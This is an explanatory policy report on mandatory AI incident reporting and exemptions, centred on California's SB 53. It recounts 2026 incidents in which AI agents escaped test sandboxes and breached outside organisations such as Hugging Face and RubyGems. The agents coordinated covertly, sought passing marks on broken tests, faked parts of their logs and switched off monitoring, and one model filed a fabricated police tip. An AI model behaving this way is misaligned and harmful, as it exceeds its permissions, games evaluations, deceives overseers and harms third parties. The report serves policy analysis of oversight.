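# Mandatory incident reporting by AI developers, and whether internal governance can justify exemptions

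## What is incident reporting, and what would an exemption from it mean?

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body about an event that caused harm or could have caused it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done this for decades, and governments now ask the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do it too. Those companies are often the first to know when a system misbehaves, because the evidence is in their own logs. They can investigate the event privately or report it to an authority that has the power to act. A minor episode in 2026 was first investigated privately and then reported to an authority.

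Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model used the form to submit a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

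Between those two dates, the company handled the problem alone. Its staff could read the transcript, work out what the test's instructions had failed to forbid, and change them. But only the police could check what they had done with the tip. They found that a spam filter had caught it and nobody had passed it on for investigation. If the filter had let it through, only the police could have removed it from a murder file, and for nine days they would not have known to look. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Two days after the police were told, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the authorities of such incidents "is not optional", though PJ Media noted that it named no penalty for a company that stays silent.

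### Developers and their internal governance

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. SB 53 places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

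Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Under a rule aimed at frontier developers, an incident like this may never be reported. The question of exemption still arises mostly for large developers, because they have elaborate safety arrangements they can cite to justify one.

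"Internal governance" here means a developer's published safety framework, safety committees, board oversight, monitoring of models and its own investigations when something goes wrong. California law already requires some of this. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they review safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how they protect its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft, and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also give employees who work on those risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, update whoever uses it monthly on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

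The company still writes the framework itself. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, but the law mostly lists the subjects the framework must address and lets the developer decide what to say about them. Thorough and thin frameworks therefore both count as internal governance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify" and supported incident reporting partly because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome.

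### Why incidents can come before release

Much of an AI model's use takes place inside the company that develops it, so incidents can happen there as well as among customers. Developers train and test models and often use them on their own projects. At any of these stages a model may be running as an agent, which means it takes actions through software tools instead of only answering questions. An agent with a live internet connection can reach outsiders whether or not the model is on sale. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came out of an OpenAI security evaluation. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which a model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department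 website and submitted it there. The department counted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, and processed none of them.

A reporting rule that starts at release would miss all of this. California law covers some of it. The state's incident form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use of a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, goes further and recommends that mandatory regimes cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

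### Hazards, near misses and harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) takes its terms from safety science. A hazard is a condition in a system that can lead to trouble when the system interacts with the outside world. The Philadelphia test had a hazard in its instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the false tip, which ended up in a spam folder. The third category is actual harm, as when an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, one of Wei and Heim's recent examples.

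Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, which nobody has shown yet, a rule that covers only serious harm would let companies keep most of the evidence to themselves.

Not all definitions of an incident require harm. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Hoefer explains that this is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of that but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications look like a full incident under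 this definition, but closer to a near miss under Wei and Heim's. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify because the instructions did not mention forms, so it is arguable whether the model crossed any limit. The definition determines how much a company would have to report, and therefore how much an exemption would be worth to it.

### Duties, recipients and purposes

A mandatory report is one required by law. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovery if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic noticed anything, so a deadline that starts at discovery, even if it had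 applied, would not have shortened most of the delay.

Voluntary reports are those a company or its staff choose to send. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that mandates generally apply to severe events such as deaths and serious injuries, while near misses are mostly reported voluntarily. They cite an estimate that device manufacturers who were required to report submitted 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database.

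Reporting to a government is also different from publishing. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This means the public cannot demand a report, but the state still receives it and may pass it on to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed. For its October 2026 cases, Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, and it also published an account that left out the names of the outside bodies, at the request of some of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

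*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share accounts of incidents and near misses with government, independent experts and one another. They would give commercially sensitive details of how they build their models only to government. A developer that shared nothing would not receive the other developers' reports.

Most of the trouble comes from the distinction between reporting for learning and reporting for accountability. Reporting for learning aims to find out why something failed and prevent it from happening again, there or elsewhere. Reporting for accountability aims to establish who was responsible and make them correct the fault or pay for it. One report could in theory do both, but Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare because the goals require conflicting designs. People who expect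 a fine have a reason to keep quiet, while a careless company has little to fear from a system that promises never to punish anyone. Hoefer argues that a candid report says what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to an engineer.

The worry is realistic for AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. But accountability can also make people safer. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that make companies tell a state's attorney general when they suffer a data breach. It found that these laws cut the number of identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies became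 more careful. The two goals also leave out a third, which is responding to an emergency while it is still happening. California's 24-hour rule serves this third goal, the only one of the three that would have mattered in Philadelphia if a detective had believed the tip.

### Four things that people call an exemption

An exemption from reporting can mean at least four arrangements, and they leave the authority knowing very different amounts.

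A developer may have no duty to report. SB 53, for example, encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. The authority then learns only what the company decides to tell it. A duty with a high reporting threshold has the same effect for incidents that fall below it. GovAI noted that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold.

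A privilege is a legal right to keep a document or communication from courts or authorities. Under a privilege, the duty to report remains, but some of the paperwork stays private. For example, a hospital might have to tell the state that a patient suffered a severe injury, while the doctor's internal account of the mistake stays out of reach of the patient's lawyers. The authority then knows that something happened but may struggle to find out why. This protection appeals to insiders. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected those reports from discovery in court.

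Under a safe harbour, a developer still reports the same information, but the law limits what the authority may do with it. Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the US aviation regulator cannot, with certain exceptions, use those reports to take action against them. That scheme is voluntary, and the space agency NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. A legislature could, however, attach the same protection to compulsory reports. GovAI recommends trialling such schemes to encourage early and candid reporting by AI developers. Of the four arrangements, this one deprives the authority of the least information, and it may even increase what the authority learns.

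Substituted compliance lets one set of controls satisfy a different legal duty. In SB 53, the California Legislature allowed the state to designate a federal reporting standard at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that declares it will follow a designated standard, and does so, also complies with California's rule. The federal standard need not require a report to California, but a developer that makes this declaration and then falls short of the standard violates state law. Both sets of rules are public. Accepting a company's private safety framework in place of a report to anyone would go much further. SB 53 does not do this, since it requires both the framework and the report from large developers.

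When someone proposes to exempt well-governed developers, it makes sense to ask which kind of exemption they mean, because an argument that justifies a safe harbour may not justify not reporting at all. Supporters of exemptions usually say that insiders understand an incident best, talk more freely in private and will fix the fault themselves. Some institutions add that they have a right to run their own affairs. The remaining questions are whether frontier developers should have to report incidents to an outside authority and, if so, whether good internal governance can justify an exemption in any of the four senses.

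## Which incidents did AI developers disclose in 2026, to whom and when?

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of the smaller incidents of 2026. In the larger ones, AI agents that should have stayed inside tests or training runs broke into a company that hosts AI models, flooded a software library with malicious uploads and accessed non-public data on a government health portal. Developers told some of the people affected within a day or two and others only after months. In the four OpenAI cases that drew the most attention, someone outside the company spoke publicly about the incident before OpenAI did.

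The table covers the main incidents that have at least some public dates. It draws on the developers' own accounts, court papers, press reports and outside research.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned of it | Developer told the victim | Developer told an authority | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents upload malicious packages to RubyGems | May | Unknown | Apparently not before 11 September | Unknown | RubyGems reported the attack on 12 May; outside researchers linked it to OpenAI on 11 September |
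| OpenAI agents fill DSEwiki, a dormant German site, with posts | Unknown | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI agent opens non-public data on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim is a government agency) | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Unknown; Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
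| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (the victim is the police) | Unknown; public by October |
| Anthropic model submits 20 incomplete US visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | By October | By October (the victim is the State Department) | Unknown; public by October |
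| OpenAI agent escapes during a training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches a New South Wales government system | Unknown; reported around the start of October | Unknown | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours (the victim is a government) | Unknown; public by 6 October |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were meant to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to a research model it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

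Signs of trouble had begun in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the notes, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The package service crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

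Part of the failure was that information did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response. The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. By OpenAI's account, those leaders still did not realise on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. This complicates any reporting deadline that starts at "discovery", because a team in May and an engineer in June each knew something that the responsible managers did not know in July.

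OpenAI made one prompt report during those weeks. On 6 July, a day after it found the compromise, it told JFrog, which makes the package software, about the flaw the agents had used. Software companies have an established custom of privately telling a vendor about flaws in its product, but they had no comparable custom for reporting an agent that had escaped from a test.

The agents found a new way out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into parts of the live service. They ran commands on 41 of the machines or processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000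 messages and files on an unapproved message board, although all of them were meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing mark anyway. The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of attempts to learn how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face published a security notice on 16 July. It had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

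On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. The responders saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and its investigators had also found the outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

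Finding out who had carried out the attack took most of the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's. OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after learning of it. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and a body that received reports from both might have matched them sooner. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, describes the episode more harshly, noting that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of its loss of control only after hearing of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows the same order. The company knew of the attack by 17 July, its monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the two only when they compared notes with Hugging Face on 20 July.

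The attack did real but limited harm. California says it occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It also found that the agents had used an account at an organisation it did not name, and had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that its platform was intact.

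### The outside inquiry and its limits

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what its agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to give them a fuller set after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

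OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation process and its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues could therefore say a lot about how the agents behaved but little about what OpenAI's staff had known and when, which is mainly what a regulator would want to know when deciding whether the company should have disclosed sooner.

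OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers stated that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their own actions, always on a small scale.

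The most telling limit, which the researchers disclosed themselves, is that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Its investigators knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that this had affected judgement calls in the drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for its openness and for setting a good precedent. That praise may be deserved, but investigators who did not need an invitation would not have had to weigh the effect of their work on future access.

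METR later called for broader investigations into what training had produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, The Decoder reported. A full inquiry might take weeks or months, so METR suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts first. In November OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, Inc. Russia reported. The evaluators will mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards work, rather than check whether a company reported its incidents.

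### RubyGems and the German wiki

Before the Hugging Face attack, there was a similar one on RubyGems, which distributes packages of code to Ruby programmers. In May somebody uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to it, and its maintainers closed new account registration for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The packages caused a related documentation service to fetch papers that were already public from British local government websites. There was also an attempt to steal users' access keys. The RubyGems team found no evidence that this succeeded, but the researchers who examined the attack could not rule it out.

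A member of the RubyGems security team announced the attack on 12 May without knowing who was behind it. The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, was the first to publicly link it to OpenAI, in an analysis published on 11 September. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the files they fetched resembled those in another incident that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reported that OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own and said they had been carrying out "benign tasks". People in the RubyGems community had told the researchers that OpenAI never informed the community of its role.

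Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's four months of silence. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own logs, even after Hugging Face had given it a reason to look, or it may have found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. No public evidence settles which is right. The first explanation would call for better monitoring, and the second for a duty to report.

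There is a little more evidence of what OpenAI knew about the incident that the Nightingale Collective had exposed a week earlier. Researchers led by the group found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The group published on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If Reuters is right, the second explanation fits this case. The harm was slight, and a company could reasonably doubt that a spammed wiki was worth announcing. But similarities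 with the wiki posts helped lead the researchers to OpenAI in the more serious RubyGems case.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent, looking for answers during a test, got into non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened personal health records. The company learned of the access in August, while reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It emailed a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches later that month. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents got into data on at least five federal and state government websites.

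The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI did not know about it for at least the first 44 days. It then waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. As in Philadelphia, a deadline running from discovery could have shortened only the wait after discovery.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He apologised, called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia, which runs the portal, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

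Kwon also said that staff had looked for technical contacts because they treated the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That would explain why news of a foreign government's data went to a general inbox. He added that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary reports, and that it would support mandatory disclosure because this would set "clear expectations".

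A much faster report also came to light at the same hearing. OpenAI had begun monitoring its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. When an agent breached a New South Wales government system, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. This was the week before the hearing, shortly after Albanese had publicly expressed disappointment about the Medicare delay. The case shows that quick notice is possible once monitoring works, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without public scrutiny.

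### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a developer disclosing an incident before anyone else did. On 30 July it announced that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" that the breaches went back to April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's about Hugging Face. The public record doesn't show when Anthropic learned of the breaches or told the three organisations, so we can't tell whether it acted quickly. In the second week of September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth unauthorised intrusion.

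Anthropic's October disclosures concerned government bodies, including the Philadelphia police and the US State Department. In both incidents, models filled in forms that anybody could use rather than breaking into a system, and the recipients had no easy way to tell that the sender was a machine. Without Anthropic's notice, the State Department would have had only 20 incomplete visa applications, and might well have blamed careless applicants. It is not public how long Anthropic knew about the applications before it told the department.

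Anthropic also told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for breaches like OpenAI's and found none. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts". This was a serious search, and reporting the negative result gave the authorities information they would not otherwise have. But Anthropic searched its own records using its own criteria.

### How much of the record is missing

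OpenAI disclosed far more in September than in August. In mid-September it published six new incidents and a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer or users did not intend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in one incident an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The company was also contacting affected organisations in batches, starting with those whose security controls its agents might have bypassed or whose services they had disrupted, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). On 25 September it added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it was removing user images that had ended up on hosting sites. By the next day it had notified more than 100 organisations,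 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

On 30 September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally demanded information about the incidents. The state says that OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter about events it had already made public and did not hand over the documents. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae, citing NBC News, reported that only 27 of those cases were public.

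No court has tested these claims. The public part of the dispute does not show how serious the other fifty or so cases were, and some may have been failed attempts. OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri cited the reports it had published and said it would keep working with the attorney general. But OpenAI had published voluntarily for months without disclosing the total of more than 80, which became public through a state investigation.

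Pusateri also said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents during tests run by Irregular, an AI security company. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose is therefore risky. OpenAI's long list may mean that its agents escaped more often, that it searched harder for incidents, or that outside researchers and a state attorney general paid it more attention. A developer that disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

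The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because an incident with an outside victim is more likely to come to light. The victim may notice it even if the developer says nothing. Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed. An incident that stays inside the company becomes known only if the developer discloses it. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, a finding that California later cited in its lawsuit. No outsider could have seen this. The finding is also relevant to every other date in the record, since a company whose agents can switch off its monitoring may not know what it has failed to report.

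OpenAI is still searching its past data for incidents. It is reviewing about 50 petabytes, reaching back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI models are doing much of the review on some 7,000 dedicated processors. OpenAI will learn of any further incidents months after they happened, and in many cases the victims will still be unaware of them.

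## What must developers report under United States law?

OpenAI may well find more incidents as it works through its old records. American law probably would not require it to report them, and probably did not require reports of most of the incidents already known. Congress has passed no general statute on AI, and the White House has relied on voluntary agreements. California's SB 53 imposes a duty to report, but mainly for events that have already killed or injured someone or caused more than a billion dollars of damage. In August a state official concluded that this duty did not cover the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach anyway, under older and more general laws.

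### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the law's text. Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters. The duty covers even models that have never been on sale, because a model counts as frontier if its training used enough computing power.

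The report can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and indicate whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but does not have to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists what policymakers would have wanted to know about the Hugging Face incident: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and then stop it, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. A report could omit all of this and still comply.

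Developers file reports through a confidential online portal. Members of the public can also use it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack. But Cal OES must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. If a report lacks detail, SB 53 gives the office no power to demand logs or question staff. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but under other laws.

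California's SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but officials can pass them to other parts of government after they "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. Nothing in the law prevents the attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that wrote it. A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident therefore has some reason to decide that it doesn't have to.

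The fine for failing to report is a weak deterrent. It depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. A large developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that. OpenAI spends more than $1 million every two days on the search of its old records. Such a company probably worries more about the embarrassment of being caught hiding an incident than about the fine.

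### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Everything depends on whether an event is a critical safety incident in the first place. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
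- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that people could easily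 find elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

The Hugging Face incident falls outside most of these categories. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the weights and loss-of-control categories. Only the catastrophe category accepts financial damage in place of injury, and two weeks of a security team's time costs far less than $1 billion.

The injury requirement also excludes some more serious incidents. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm. The state could already learn about many harmful incidents from hospitals, police or the news.

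The 24-hour deadline has the same weakness. It applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents and that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If agents escaped from a test through a software flaw, without deceiving anyone, and got into a hospital's network, the danger to patients might be imminent. A responsible company would surely call the hospital, and might face a ruinous lawsuit if it did not, but SB 53 would not require it to warn anybody until a patient came to harm.

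SB 53 protects employees for disclosing more than their employers must report. It covers staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The whistleblower chapter also uses a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not change what the company must report.

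### Did the deception category cover Hugging Face?

If the breach was reportable, it was because the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena examined this possibility in July, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role. The law requires all of its conditions to be met, and they concluded that the breach might meet some of them but that it was far from clear that it met them all.

A model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena also considered a more innocent reading, in which the agents used every means available to finish the task. At the time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Much of the attack relied on software flaws and exposed login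 credentials, which is closer to breaking through a control than to deceiving anyone.

The outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research provided some of the missing evidence on 26 August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the inquiry found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that deception took place. It is less clear that these small falsifications helped the agents defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and SB 53 covers only deception used for that purpose.

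The breach also happened during an evaluation, and commentators disagree about whether that exempts it from reporting. The public broadcaster KQED reported in July, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion applies to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit security flaws. Arnold and Llerena draw the same distinction, and add that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed the test with an attack on a real company in mind. The exclusion also appears only in the deception category, so an injury caused by a model during a test would still count.

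Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest requirement for the breach to meet. It hurt nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and the legislature cannot have meant every improvement to count.

There is also a good case that the breach revealed something important about catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer as two ways a catastrophe could happen, and the breach involved both. An event can reveal a large risk while doing little damage, which is why engineers study near misses. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building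 AI without safeguards* (2026), it described the attack as evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". After publishing those words, OpenAI would struggle to persuade a regulator that the breach revealed nothing important about catastrophic risk.

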